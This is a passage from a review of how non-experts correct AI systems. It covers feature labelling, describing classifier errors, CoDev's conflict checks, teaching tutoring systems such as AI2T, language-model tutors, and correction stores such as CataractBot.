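In *End-User Feature Labeling*, Das, Moore and colleagues (2013) gave 43 participants 24 messages about computers, things for sale, medicine or outer space, each labelled with its correct topic. Participants had up to 12 minutes to highlight whatever they thought would help a program recognise the topic in future. Thirty-nine were students, and the researchers excluded anyone who studied computer science or had a background in machine learning. Unlike the practitioners, participants got no scores or other feedback from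 a classifier while they worked.

The average participant marked 32 items, or about eight per topic. About 40% of these were not in the classifiers' vocabulary, including phrases such as "space shuttle" and combinations such as "cold" with "flu". A programmer couldn't have supplied every combination in advance, because there would be far too many for a classifier to learn from.

The researchers then tried several ways of adding these hints to classifiers trained on only the 24 messages. One was to raise the starting count for a marked word in naive Bayes, much as EluciDebug does when a user drags a bar. Another was to give more weight to the training messages on a topic when a new message contained words that participants had marked for that topic. All the methods that learned only from labelled messages improved significantly when they used the participants' hints, including the new phrases,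 and naive Bayes did best.

Das and colleagues also had a program pick the words that best separated the topics across the whole collection, and these led to F1 scores up to about 10% higher than the participants' hints did. The program's top choice for medicine was "writes". No participant marked it, because people chose words by their meaning and "writes" has nothing to do with medicine. A word like "writes" may be useful only in this collection, so the participants' choices might generalize better to messages from elsewhere, but the study didn't test that.

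The same hints could also do harm with some methods. Some methods also learn from unlabelled messages by guessing their topics and training on the guesses. With ten ideal hints per topic, one of these methods reached an F1 score of 0.81, compared with 0.64 for a similar classifier that used no hints. With the participants' hints, it did worse than the no-hint classifier, probably because poor hints led to wrong guesses, which the method then trained on. A test with perfect corrections would have ranked this method among the good ones, but in practice people's hints would have made the results worse.

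### Saying in words what a classifier gets wrong

A classifier can learn a false rule that happens to work on its training data. For example, if most of the waterbirds in its training photographs are on water, it may learn to recognise water and then misclassify a duck standing in a wood. *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that lets people correct such a rule with a short description.

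The user sees pictures from one category, with the classifier's correct answers on one side and its mistakes on the other. The user then completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it", for instance with "forest". CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, sorts the pictures into those that fit the description and those that don't. A score measures how well this sorting separates the mistakes from the correct answers, and the user can try other wordings.

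The system then divides the training images of that category in the same way and retrains the last layer of the classifier to make this number as small as possible:

larger of (average error on images that fit the description, average error on images that don't)

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all images, so a classifier can do well by getting the many ducks on water right, even if it misclassifies the few in woods. That doesn't work here, because the group with the larger error determines the result.

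Lee and colleagues recruited 26 people online who had some programming experience but weren't required to know machine learning. Participants spent an average of 2.7 minutes with each of two classifiers, one for birds and one for blond hair. The main measure was accuracy on the worst group, the combination of category and misleading feature that the classifier got wrong most often.

| | Worst group | All images |
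|---|---|---|
| Birds, standard training | 63.4% | 96.0% |
| Birds, after participants' descriptions | 69.8% | 84.1% |
| Hair, standard training | 31.1% | 95.4% |
| Hair, after participants' descriptions | 83.7% | 93.2% |

The hair classifier gained more than 50 points on its worst group and lost about two overall. Some of the gain did not require human help, because giving both categories equal weight in training already raised the worst group to 65.8%. Participants also noticed mistakes on people with dark blond or bleached hair that the researchers hadn't known about.

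Correcting the bird classifier raised its accuracy on its worst group by about six points but lowered its accuracy on all images by 12. In 1,000 pictures with the same mixture of birds and backgrounds, mistakes would rise from 40 to about 159. Whether the correction is worth it depends on how often the classifier will be used on pictures of birds in unusual places.

These averages also overstate how well participants did, because they include only each person's most successful description, which the researchers chose afterwards using an answer key. Even these best results varied widely for birds, with a standard deviation of nine points, so some people's best description probably did not improve accuracy on the worst group over standard training. The best participant reached 82.5% accuracy on the worst group and 90.7% overall, so a well-chosen description can help the worst group more than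 the average suggests, with a smaller loss of overall accuracy.

The underlying model matters at least as much as the person. When one of the researchers wrote the descriptions for the bird classifier, overall accuracy fell by 12 points, just as it had for the participants. With a larger version of CLIP, a researcher's descriptions lowered overall accuracy by only 0.6 points. The gain was also smaller, about two points, because the larger model already relied less on backgrounds.

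The researchers also corrected a classifier for ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They found 31 groups of images that it classified poorly, such as sliding doors on cars. Their descriptions raised average accuracy on these groups from 21.1% to 28.7% but lowered overall accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. Specialists who had built the tool made these corrections, so the results show what the method can do at its best.

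Some of the 26 participants struggled to describe a misconception. A few wrote something too general to use or just named the category, and others noticed only large, obvious objects. Lee and colleagues add that the method can't handle problems that require specialist knowledge or are hard to put into words, and that CLIP has limited coverage of fields such as medical imaging. A radiologist might describe an error accurately in terms that CLIP can't match to an image.

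### Keeping one correction from undoing another

Corrections can also conflict, especially when several people make them. Khani and Ribeiro (2023), in *Collaborative Development of NLP models*, designed CoDev for this situation. Each user teaches a text classifier a "concept", such as the rule that mentioning a religion doesn't make a sentence positive or negative.

CoDev trains a small local model on the user's examples of the concept and a global model on everything, including the original data and other users' concepts. The local model covers only one concept, so it can learn from a few examples. GPT-3, an older language model, then writes new sentences, and CoDev looks for those on which the two models disagree. At least one model must be wrong about each of these, so the user's label is sure to be informative. CoDev retrains both models on the new labels and repeats the process until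 it finds no more disagreements.

In one trial, the global model wrongly rated "Alice practices Islam daily" as negative. The local model rated "Alice is a radical Islamist" as neutral, which the user also considered wrong. The user's first few examples had taught the local model too broad a rule. Most people would not think of both sentences in advance, but they can easily judge them when they see them.

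A small calculation in the paper shows how two sets of correct examples can produce a wrong rule. Suppose a model multiplies three inputs by three weights and adds the results. In the user's example, inputs (1, 1, 0) should give 2, and the local model fits this with the weights (1, 1, 0). In the original data, (0, 1, 1) should give 2. If the global model uses the smallest weights that fit both examples, they are (2/3, 4/3, 2/3). The third input now affects the result, although it has no effect in the local model. For the inputs (0, 0, 1), the local model predicts 0 and the global model predicts 2/3. If the user confirms that 0 is correct, the global model's weights become (0, 2, 0), which fit all three examples.

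When a user adds a concept, CoDev compares the new global model with the local models for all the earlier concepts, much as programmers rerun old tests after changing their code. The user then labels more examples only where new disagreements appear.

Khani and Ribeiro compared CoDev with AdaTest, an earlier tool that also used GPT-3 to find errors but did not check for collisions. They tested both on a classifier that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. With each tool, they taught the classifier one concept, added a second that might interfere, and examined 50 sentences on which its answer had changed. For one pair of concepts, adding the second broke 24 answers and fixed 2 with AdaTest, but broke 7 and fixed 5 with CoDev. For another pair, it broke 18 and fixed 18 with AdaTest, but broke 9 and fixed 20 with CoDev.

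CoDev did much less damage, though in the first pair it still broke slightly more than it fixed. The comparison somewhat favours CoDev, because the researchers started it with the examples AdaTest's creators had already collected and then added more. All 50 sentences came from cases where the answer had changed, so 7 in 50 doesn't measure how often side effects occur on ordinary questions.

In another experiment, a simulated user began with ten product reviews in which every mention of "battery life" was positive and every mention of "my skin" was negative. Adding more reviews with the same bias reduced accuracy on an unbiased mix of reviews from 82.6% to 80.7%, because the classifier learned to predict sentiment from the product. CoDev instead raised accuracy to 94.5% by requesting labels for reviews that the biased examples had left out.

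There is little evidence from real users. Four people, three of whom had no prior knowledge of AI, tried CoDev for five to seven rounds. All four reported that the classifier had moved closer to what they wanted, but Khani and Ribeiro did not measure this. Eventually, the sentences became so borderline that the users no longer knew the right answer. When two users want different answers to the same sentence, CoDev can only reveal the conflict, and someone still has to resolve it.

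### Which corrections helped

Corrections helped most when they gave the classifier information it lacked. EluciDebug started with ten filed messages, and its users added 34 or 35 words each. The participants who marked phrases in newsgroup messages were correcting classifiers trained on only 24 examples. The film-review practitioners could only remove words from a classifier already trained on 400 reviews, and they made no measurable improvement. The simulations by Wu and colleagues fit this pattern. Changing words helped slightly when the classifier had 500 examples, made no clear difference with 1,000, and did harm with 5,000.

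Today's assistants have learned from far more text than any of these classifiers did. If the pattern carries over, experts will gain little by adjusting how an assistant handles general knowledge, and more by supplying the local knowledge it lacks.

Labelling examples with the right answers was slow but dependable. It produced the most accurate classifiers in the EluciDebug study, and Wu and colleagues thought it might be a better use of people's time than editing word lists. Das and colleagues cite earlier research that found marking a word takes about a fifth as long as labelling a document. An expert with ten minutes to spare may therefore do better by marking a few well-chosen words, while a department that can share the work should probably collect labels.

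Repeated small adjustments to raise a score did not help, even when trained people made them. Describing a general fault in words achieved much more per minute, but the side effects ranged from negligible to severe, and participants couldn't foresee them. Judging specific cases where an old rule conflicts with a new one looks safer, and experts find it easier than writing rules, but its measured successes so far come from researchers and simulated users.

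## What happened when non-programmers taught tutoring systems

Most people who corrected classifiers did so by labelling examples, adjusting words or describing a fault. Education researchers have let people teach a program a whole procedure, such as adding fractions, by showing it how to solve a few problems and then marking its attempts. Each step in these problems is either right or wrong, so researchers can measure how much the program learned and often see where the teaching failed.

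### Machine teaching

In *Machine Teaching*, Simard, Amershi and colleagues at Microsoft (2017) distinguished machine-learning research, which improves the algorithm that turns examples into a model, from machine-teaching research, which tries to make the teacher more productive. The teacher is a person who chooses examples, labels them, points out useful features or breaks a difficult concept into simpler ones. They argued that there would never be enough machine-learning specialists to build all the models people wanted. They hoped to turn tens of millions of domain experts into teachers, using tools that hide the algorithms.

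They also compared teaching to programming and expected teachers to make mistakes regularly, which they called teaching "bugs". Some trouble comes from teachers changing their minds. Someone who teaches a program to recognise web pages about gardening may at first include botanical gardens and later decide to leave them out. She has to relabel pages if she has only labelled them "gardening" or "not gardening", but if she taught botanical gardens as a separate concept, she only has to change how the two concepts relate.

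In *Machine Teaching by Domain Experts*, Pinhanez (2019) complained that labelling reduces an expert's knowledge to pairs of inputs and outputs, and that experts dislike the work and do it inconsistently. He wanted them to also use definitions, procedures and demonstrations, as they would with a human pupil. Both papers are manifestos and offer little evidence that such teaching works, but research on arithmetic tutoring systems has provided some.

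### Tutors that check every step

An intelligent tutoring system gives pupils practice problems on a screen and responds to each step they take. One type, the model-tracing tutor, contains rules for all the acceptable ways to solve a problem. For example, a pupil adding 189 and 542 gets 11 in the ones column, so they have to write a 1 below the line and carry a 1 to the next column, in either order. The tutor should accept both orders, reject anything else, and show a correct next step to a pupil who is stuck.

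These tutors teach well, in some studies as well as human tutors or better, but they take a long time to build. The usual estimate is 200 to 300 hours of development for one hour of instruction, which *Designing Teachable Systems for Intelligent Tutor Authoring* (Gupta and MacLellan, 2021) traces to work from 2009. A developer has to study how experts solve the problems and what pupils misunderstand, then write rules that cover every approach a pupil might reasonably take.

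The Cognitive Tutor Authoring Tools (CTAT) reduced the estimate to between 50 and 100 hours. In CTAT's "example-tracing" method, the person building a tutor solves a problem in every acceptable way, and the software records the solutions as a graph. Building a tutor for a single problem this way takes no programming, but each graph only fits problems of the same form. Three-digit addition has eight forms, because each of the three columns may or may not produce a carry, so it needs eight graphs, each with a spreadsheet of formulas to fill in new numbers.

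SimStudent replaced the recording with a program that generalises from demonstrations. The program attempts one step at a time, and the author either says whether the step is right or demonstrates a better one. This works well for producing a program that can solve problems, but a tutor also has to recognise correct ways to solve a problem that it would not have chosen.

The Apprentice Learner is a framework for building similar programs from interchangeable parts. In *Domain General Tutor Authoring with Apprentice Learner Models* (2020), MacLellan and Koedinger applied it to eight kinds of tutor, using the same small set of built-in knowledge for each. In *An Interaction Design for Machine Teaching to Develop AI Tutors* (2020), Weitekamp, Harpstead and Koedinger gave it a new interface that lists every step the program classifies as correct. The person building the tutor can then reject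 wrong steps and demonstrate missing ones.

Ten students of educational technology used this interface to teach a tutoring system three-digit addition. Their tutors handled a median of 92% of the tested situations correctly after a median of 41 minutes of teaching. With CTAT, the same people completed a median of 13% of the work in about 45 minutes, though the researchers measured progress differently for the two tools.

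None of the ten participants reached 100%, but most believed they had. The researchers could reach 100% themselves in about 20 minutes, so the program could learn the procedure. They found that participants were usually unaware of their mistakes, which limits the value of an undo button. Even a participant who noticed a wrong mark had trouble repairing it, because the program gave the old mark as much weight as the new one. She had to repeat the correct mark several times to outweigh the wrong one.

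### How AI2T learns a procedure

Weitekamp, Harpstead and Koedinger (2024) tried to fix these problems with a new system, AI2T. The person teaching it starts with a blank worksheet of text boxes and buttons, enters a problem and solves it herself. For 4/5 × 8/3, she might first write 15 in the box for the new denominator.

AI2T then searches for a formula that explains the 15. It combines functions from a small library, such as adding, multiplying and taking the last digit, until they produce 15 from the numbers on the screen. Here 5 × 3 fits. Other demonstrations are ambiguous. If the author turns 2 and 2 into 4, she may have added or multiplied. If she multiplied but AI2T uses addition, it will later turn 3 and 3 into 6 instead of 9. Some demonstrations have thousands of possible explanations. The author can narrow them down by clicking on the numbers she used, describing the formula in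 words or choosing from a list.

On the next problem, AI2T applies what it has learned and proposes every step it predicts is correct. The author marks each proposal right or wrong, and a prompt reminds her to demonstrate any acceptable step that is missing. She normally solves only two or three problems completely by hand and spends the rest of the session mostly marking proposals.

AI2T learns from the marks when to use each skill. In one of the paper's examples, it proposes multiplying the numerators to solve 1/9 + 1/3. The product is correct, but the step is for multiplying fractions, and adding these requires a common denominator first. When the author marks the proposal wrong, AI2T has to find a condition that allows the step in 4/5 × 8/3 but excludes it here.

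AI2T also learns how steps fit together, which Weitekamp and colleagues call process-learning. At first it allows only the author's order of steps, and it relaxes this when she shows that some steps can come in any order. Converting two fractions to a common denominator takes four steps, which a pupil can do in 24 orders. AI2T treats the four steps as a group, so the author doesn't have to mark them separately for every order.

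The researchers scored each finished tutor by its model-tracing completeness:

completeness = situations in which the tutor allows every correct next step and no incorrect one ÷ all situations tested

A situation here is the worksheet at one point in a solution. Under this strict measure, a situation counts as a failure if the tutor accepts only three of four correct next steps, although many pupils would never notice the missing one.

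The standard for completeness needs to be strict because a pupil passes through many situations in each problem. If a problem has eight steps and the failures are spread evenly, a tutor with 92% completeness handles all eight correctly only about half the time (0.92⁸ ≈ 0.51). At 99%, it does so about 92% of the time.

### Ten people, then ten more

Weitekamp and colleagues ran two studies with ten people each. Participants taught addition and then fractions, and stopped when they believed their tutor would handle any new problem correctly. The researchers then tested each tutor on 100 held-out problems.

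| | First study: addition | First study: fractions | Second study: addition | Second study: fractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors tested | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Tutors with 100% completeness | 3 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Median completeness | 95% | 89% | 100% | 99% |
| Lowest completeness | 57% | 38% | 89% | 39% |
| Typical time (minutes) | about 30 | about 30 | 22 | 22 |

The first study used an early version without process-learning. Although its participants taught an easier form of addition, in which pupils write a 0 when there is nothing to carry, only three succeeded. For the second study, the researchers added process-learning and a window that takes the author through all the proposals for each step. They did not assign people to the two versions at random, so we can't tell from these studies how much each change contributed.

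Simulations suggest that process-learning made a large difference. With a simulated author who never made a mistake, the version with process-learning reached an average completeness of 99.7% after 20 addition problems, compared with 85.5% for the version without it. After 100 problems, all 40 runs with process-learning had reached 100%, compared with 19 of 40 without it. The program could therefore learn addition completely if the teaching was good enough.

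Nine of the ten participants in the second study were graduate students, and the tenth developed instructional technology professionally. Six rated themselves as having little programming experience. These six did at least as well as the others. Four of them reached 100% on fractions, compared with one of the four who had more programming experience. The sample is tiny, but the result resembles the one for film reviews, where a background in machine learning gave people no visible advantage.

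The five successful fraction tutors had been taught with 14 to 21 problems, and the other five with 9 to 16. According to the researchers, three participants fell short because they stopped teaching too early. Those three tutors scored between 89% and 99%, so they had most of the procedure right.

The two worst fraction tutors scored 40% and 39%. Both authors had made mistakes during training that they failed to find and fix. According to Weitekamp and colleagues, one of the more damaging mistakes was teaching a wrong skill, either through a wrong demonstration or by accepting a formula that gave the right number for the wrong reason. AI2T then applied that skill wherever it seemed to fit. The author couldn't delete the skill directly and had to remove all the examples behind it one by one. The same two people also had the lowest scores for addition, at 91% and 89%.

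All ten participants had declared their fraction tutors finished, but half of them were wrong. Without the held-out test, the participant whose tutor scored 39% would have had as much reason to release it as those whose tutors were perfect.

Participants also had more help than they would in a school. The researchers supplied the worksheets and the function library, answered questions, and warned participants who began to teach the wrong procedure. They also chose the first seven addition problems, whereas participants chose all the fraction problems themselves. This may partly explain why more participants succeeded at addition, even though they had already practised with the tool by the time they taught fractions.

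### A score for how much the program has learned

AI2T shows a certainty score beside each step it proposes, to help authors decide when to stop. A score of 100% marks a step as certainly correct, and −100% marks it as certainly wrong.

The score comes from STAND, the part of AI2T that learns when to use a skill. When the author has made only a few marks, many conditions usually fit them. Suppose she has approved "multiply the numerators" for 4/5 × 8/3 and rejected it for 1/9 + 1/3. The right condition may be that the sign is ×, but so far "the first numerator is 4" fits just as well. STAND keeps all the good candidates, instead of picking one as most methods would, and compares their predictions. For 4/7 + 2/7 the two conditions give different predictions, so the score is low, and the author's mark on that problem will eliminate one of them.

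In simulations, Weitekamp and colleagues checked how often a change in the score went in the right direction, up for correct steps and down for incorrect ones. Two standard methods, random forests and XGBoost, were right about half the time, no better than chance. STAND was right considerably more often overall, but it was worse than chance for the first 60 problems, and the participants in the second study taught addition with only 9 to 14 problems. The simulation left out process-learning, so the complete AI2T may do better, but the result gives authors little reason to trust a rising score early in a session.

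A very high score is better evidence that a step is correct. When STAND gave a step 100%, the step was correct 99.8% of the time in addition and every time in fractions. Steps with scores of 90% or more were correct 93% of the time in addition and 96% in fractions, and XGBoost did better in that range. One of the paper's screenshots shows two wrong steps with scores of 97%. An author should therefore keep teaching until the scores reach 100%.

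Only five of the ten participants noticed the scores, which the researchers deliberately did not point out. Four used them to decide when to stop, and three of those four reached 100% on both topics, compared with two of the six who didn't use them. One participant said they "definitely would have stopped teaching it earlier" without the scores. The scores may have helped, but careful people may also be more likely to notice a small number on the screen. Brief instruction would probably get more people to use them.

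The score depends on the author's marks, so it can't reveal that she has consistently marked a wrong step as right. It also appears only beside steps that AI2T has proposed, so a correct step that the program has failed to propose has no score.

### What people with teaching experience built

Thirteen of the 14 participants in *Apprentice Tutor Builder* (Smith, Gupta and MacLellan, 2024) had taught at levels from primary school to college. The participants watched a three-minute video, built worksheets by dragging boxes into place, and taught the program behind the worksheets by demonstrating and giving yes-or-no marks.

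One task was to multiply fractions and add fractions with equal denominators. The other was to square numbers that end in 5, using a trick. To square 35, a pupil takes the 3, adds 1 to get 4, multiplies 3 by 4 to get 12, and puts 25 after it, which gives 1,225.

All 14 participants built both worksheets, and 13 taught programs that solved all 30 test problems. The remaining participant's program solved only two of ten fraction multiplications. This person had used only training problems with a 1 in at least one numerator, such as 1/3 times 5/7, where copying the 5 gives the right numerator. The program had therefore learned to copy instead of multiply. Each demonstration was correct, but the examples were too similar to expose the false rule.

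The test was also easier to pass than the one for AI2T. Smith and colleagues checked whether each program could solve a problem in at least one way, and did not require it to recognise every acceptable step. Their 13 successes out of 14 are therefore not comparable with AI2T's five out of ten on fractions.

Participants did very little checking. Once the program had solved a fraction problem without help, those with little programming experience gave it an average of 0.33 more problems, and those with more experience gave it 2.25. On the second task, the averages were 1.0 for the less experienced group and 0.15 for the more experienced group. Several people weren't sure when to stop, and one suggested that the tool should recommend how many problems to give. That would not have helped the participant who liked numerators of 1, unless the tool also chose some of the problems.

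In *Interactive machine teaching*, Ramos and colleagues (2020) built an assistant into a teaching tool to guide people without machine-learning expertise as they taught a model. They based the guidance on patterns from expert teaching. Taneja, Sikka and Goel (2022) report in *Human-AI Interaction Design in Machine Teaching* that the guided teachers felt less frustrated and exhausted than unguided ones, but that their models performed no better.

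There may have been little room for improvement, because training videos of three to five minutes had already brought newcomers up to the level of expert teachers. Reducing frustration still helps when experts tire of the work as quickly as the teaching consultants who helped build a chatbot. But teachers who feel better about the process may also feel more confident in the result, even though the result in this study was the same.

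### Why exact rules can reach 100%

AI2T can learn addition completely because the procedure is a short program made of parts already in its library. For example, the digit below a column is the last digit of the sum of the numbers above it. Once AI2T has found that formula and the right conditions for using it, it gives the correct digit for every combination of numbers, including those no author tried.

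Completeness is also measurable in arithmetic, because a worksheet has a limited number of boxes and a correct reference tutor can list every acceptable next step. The skills are separate, so a developer could add a button that deletes a bad skill without changing the others.

The tradeoff is that AI2T can learn only a narrow range of tasks. Someone has to program any function that its library lacks. It can't read word problems or diagrams, and the version in the studies handled addition only for two three-digit numbers. Weitekamp and colleagues tested just two topics, chosen partly because they expected untrained people to remember them.

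A correction to a language model has no such guarantee. When a teacher tells a chatbot not to reveal the answer before the pupil has tried, the instruction makes some replies more likely and others less likely, but it isn't a rule that the program executes the same way every time. Nobody can list every acceptable reply to a confused pupil, so a teacher can at best test a sample of conversations. People who stop too soon, choose similar examples or overlook their own mistakes when teaching a tutoring system will probably do the same when they correct a chatbot.

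### Language-model tutors since 2025

Language models no longer need a teacher to show them how to add fractions, but this change is recent. In *TutorGym*, Weitekamp, Siddiqui and MacLellan (2025) placed four models from 2024 inside existing tutoring systems covering 223 topics. None did better than chance at recognising wrong steps. The best model on each of the three platforms produced a correct next step 52% to 71% of the time. Current models are far stronger, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

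Newer results are much better. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. LearnLM, a model its developers had fine-tuned for teaching, drafted messages to pupils, and expert tutors revised each draft until they would have been happy to send it themselves. The tutors approved 76.4% of the drafts after changing at most two characters. Pupils who worked with LearnLM later solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topics, compared with 60.7% for pupils who had only human tutors.

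Each of the tutors' edits corrected a message before a pupil saw it. The trial tested whether supervised tutoring works, so it doesn't show whether an edit could have improved the next draft. An approval doesn't prove that a draft was right either, since the physicians sent faulty replies to patients.

*Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) compares replies to the same pupils' errors and finds that larger models' replies are rated, on average, nearly as highly as expert tutors'. A highly rated reply may not help a pupil learn, however. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), Adak, Hazra and colleagues examined 88 studies of language-model tutors and found that 77 evaluated teaching quality, but only 34 measured an outcome for the learner or the task. Adak and colleagues conclude that such tutors can improve learning, depending on how they teach,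 how engaged the pupils are and how researchers measure the gain.

Some developers combine a language model with an exact program that decides what is correct. *LeanTutor* (2026) describes a tutor for mathematical proofs that uses Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. On 21 incorrect proofs, its feedback was more accurate and relevant than that of a language model alone. The test included only proofs that the system had successfully translated into Lean's language, so the tutor would probably do worse on students' proofs in general. In *CircuTutor* (2026), a tutor for electrical circuits, a simulation determines how the circuit behaves and rules link wrong answers to likely misconceptions. The language model only varies the follow-up exercises. If a teacher corrected one of the rules, the change would be as exact as in AI2T.

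Language models have also reduced the work of building a tutor. *A Guiding Framework for K-12 Teachers in Creating AI-powered Learning Technologies* (2026) describes a workshop in which schoolteachers explained in plain language what they wanted and AI wrote the code. The system in *From Tools to Teacher-Built Teammates* (Kadir, 2026) works from a similar description, but adds a preview, safety checks and a review before other people can install the result. The old estimate of 200 to 300 hours is a poor guide to tools made this way. Writing the rules takes much less time, but someone still has to check whether they are right.

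*PromptDecipher* (Koyama, Xiao and Stamper, 2026) looked at 121 chatbots that instructors had made during an online course. The instructors had specified the subject matter well, but almost none had tested their chatbots systematically before releasing them.

Their own tool lets a teacher correct a chatbot's reply to a simulated pupil instead of writing instructions. A language model compares the two versions, infers what the teacher wanted and proposes a small change to the chatbot's instructions. For instance, if the teacher replaced an answer with a hint, the new instruction might tell the chatbot to ask a guiding question first. The tool then reruns every test conversation the teacher has approved and warns her if any got worse. She can't publish the chatbot until she has completed at least one such cycle.

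This makes checking for side effects part of the teacher's normal work, which neither AI2T nor the Apprentice Tutor Builder did. Koyama and colleagues planned to try it with hundreds of instructors in autumn 2026, and their paper has no results from users. The check also needs varied test conversations, because if they are all as similar as those fractions with a 1 in the numerator, the chatbot can pass every one despite having learned the wrong lesson.

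## Storing corrections and retrieving them later

PromptDecipher adds a teacher's corrections to the chatbot's standing instructions, which works for ten corrections but becomes unwieldy with several hundred. A retrieval memory keeps the corrections in a separate store and, for each question, adds only those that seem relevant. Anyone with access to the store can read, edit or delete an entry.

### From a doctor's remark to a later answer

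Doctors at an eye hospital in Bangalore, India, spent 24 weeks correcting a chatbot in this way. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment…* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) describes one correction. Someone asked whether a patient could eat oily food after cataract surgery, and the chatbot suggested keeping to the usual diet. A doctor wrote "Avoid oily food after surgery", because oily food could make the patient cough and strain the eyes. Six things have to go right before a remark like this can change a later answer.

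The program has to record the correction so that it makes sense outside the conversation. An entry that says "No, two weeks" can't be understood later unless it also includes the question. The reason for the correction is worth keeping too, because a later reader may need it to judge whether the advice still applies.

The entry then needs a scope. The doctor didn't say how long after surgery the advice holds, or whether it applies to all patients or only the doctor's own. If the scope is too wide, the chatbot will warn people against eating chips two years after their operation. If it is too narrow, the entry will help only people who write "oily food".

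The entry may duplicate or contradict something already stored, such as a leaflet that recommends the usual diet. Unless someone resolves the conflict, the search can return either one.

To match a new question with the stored ones, many systems turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers calculated so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists a and b:

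similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If the stored question is (3, 4) and a new one is (4, 3), their similarity is (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. If the new question is (4, −3), the similarity is (12 − 12) ÷ 25 = 0. The program fetches the entry if the similarity is above a threshold, perhaps 0.8.

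No similarity threshold is right for every question, because similar wording doesn't guarantee that a correction applies. The doctor's advice covers "Can my father have samosas on Sunday?", though that question hardly resembles the original. "Can the patient use oily eye drops?" is much closer in wording but is about something else. A threshold low enough to retrieve the correction for the samosa question would also retrieve it for the eye-drop question.

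The program then places the matching entries in the model's input, usually only the best few. An entry that ranks fourth has no effect if the program uses three. Even when an entry is included, the model may ignore or misread it.

If each of these six steps worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, the correction would reach only about 74% of the answers it should change (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74).

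### An early version with GPT-3

In *MemPrompt*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2022) paired GPT-3 with a store of users' corrections. When someone asked "What word is similar to good?", GPT-3 might offer "wood", which only sounds similar. It also stated how it had understood the question, so a user could explain that "similar to" meant "with a similar meaning" without knowing the right answer. The program stored the correction with the original question and added it to the prompt whenever a later question was similar enough.

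Madaan and colleagues simulated the users. GPT-3 correctly interpreted 37% of questions about word meanings and sounds without stored corrections, and 98% when relevant corrections were retrieved and added to the prompt. Filling the prompt with as many recent corrections as would fit, relevant or not, gave only 80%. On scrambled words, however, the unselective prompt did as well as retrieval (91% and 90%), so selecting relevant corrections doesn't always help.

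Moral judgements were harder to match. Filing a false time sheet and telling your parents you are studying when you are at a party both involve lying to authority, but their descriptions share few words. GPT-3 judged 34.4% of such situations correctly without the store, 38.5% with a standard search and 45.2% with a search that the researchers had built for the purpose. More than half of the gain came from better matching.

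Madaan and colleagues also examined a sample of GPT-3's apparent misunderstandings. In 18% of them, the search had fetched an irrelevant entry. In 50%, an unimportant detail had distracted the model, sometimes because the entry it received only partly applied. In most of the rest, the model's answer was correct but worded differently from the answer key. A current model would rarely confuse a synonym with a sound-alike, but much newer systems still fetch the wrong entry or misapply the right one.

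MemPrompt served one user at a time. Madaan and colleagues warned that a store shared by several users might fill up with incompatible entries, and this happened in Bangalore.

### Doctors correcting a cataract chatbot

CataractBot answers questions about cataract surgery on WhatsApp for patients and their attendants, usually relatives. The hospital's doctors may see about 50 patients and perform about ten operations in a day, so the designers kept the doctors' part small (Ramjee, Sachdeva and colleagues, *CataractBot*, 2024). The chatbot searches material chosen by hospital staff and immediately sends an answer marked as unverified. The patient's surgeon then receives both the question and the answer, and clicks "Yes" if the answer is accurate and complete. A surgeon who clicks "No" types a short correction, which may be informal or misspelt, and the program merges it with the first answer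 for the patient. Coordinators, who handle things like appointments and insurance, do the same for practical questions. A senior surgeon later decides which corrected answers to store.

Between December 2023 and May 2024, 318 patients and attendants sent the chatbot 1,992 messages. Sachdeva and colleagues report that the five doctors and two coordinators who checked its answers rated 65.6% accurate and complete in the first four weeks and 84.6% in the last four. The study is unusually relevant because practising specialists corrected a real assistant during their normal work. About 66% of their medical corrections added information that the chatbot lacked, and only 8% changed a fact. This is consistent with the classifier experiments, where corrections helped most when they supplied something new.

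The improvement may have other causes, though. In a later journal article, *Utility of an LLM-powered experts-in-the-loop chatbot…*, Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the study had no control group. Patients may have asked easier questions towards the end, or the experts may have clicked "Yes" more readily as they got used to the chatbot. Some of the experts' ratings also look generous, since they marked 48 of the chatbot's 241 "I don't know" replies accurate and complete. A fairer test would have asked the chatbot the same held-out questions with the original store and again with the final one.

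The senior surgeon reviewed 290 proposed entries, rejecting 85, editing 104 and accepting only 101 unchanged. (Counting edited entries as approved, that is a 70.7% approval rate; the journal article gives 73.5%.) In some edits, the surgeon deliberately broadened the entry by replacing dates and staff names with terms that applied to every patient. Another edit removed a condition. A doctor had written that a patient could read if comfortable with their existing glasses, but the stored version said only that patients could resume reading.

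Approved answers could still contradict each other. The chatbot told people that they could take a "head bath" ten days after surgery, and one doctor confirmed this. Another doctor changed it to two weeks, and the senior surgeon added that answer to the store as well. Because the chatbot builds each answer from three passages in the store, it began to reply "10 days", "2 weeks" or "10-14 days". Doctors kept correcting it to match their own preferences. When someone asked about using a sewing machine, the operating doctor recommended waiting a month, and the senior surgeon changed this to about three weeks.

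None of these doctors was necessarily wrong, so there is no single fix rate to calculate. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest giving each doctor a separate part of the store. This would limit such corrections to the doctor's own patients, which is probably what the doctor intended. But a doctor's real mistakes would also stay there, where colleagues would be less likely to notice them.

The experts left 25% of the practical questions unchecked, compared with 1.3% of the medical ones. Many practical questions concerned a single patient, such as the time of an operation, so the answers couldn't be stored to save anyone work later. Sachdeva and colleagues attribute the skipped questions partly to this lack of reward. But most of them arrived during the rush on the day before surgery and were mainly the two coordinators' responsibility, so workload may explain just as much.

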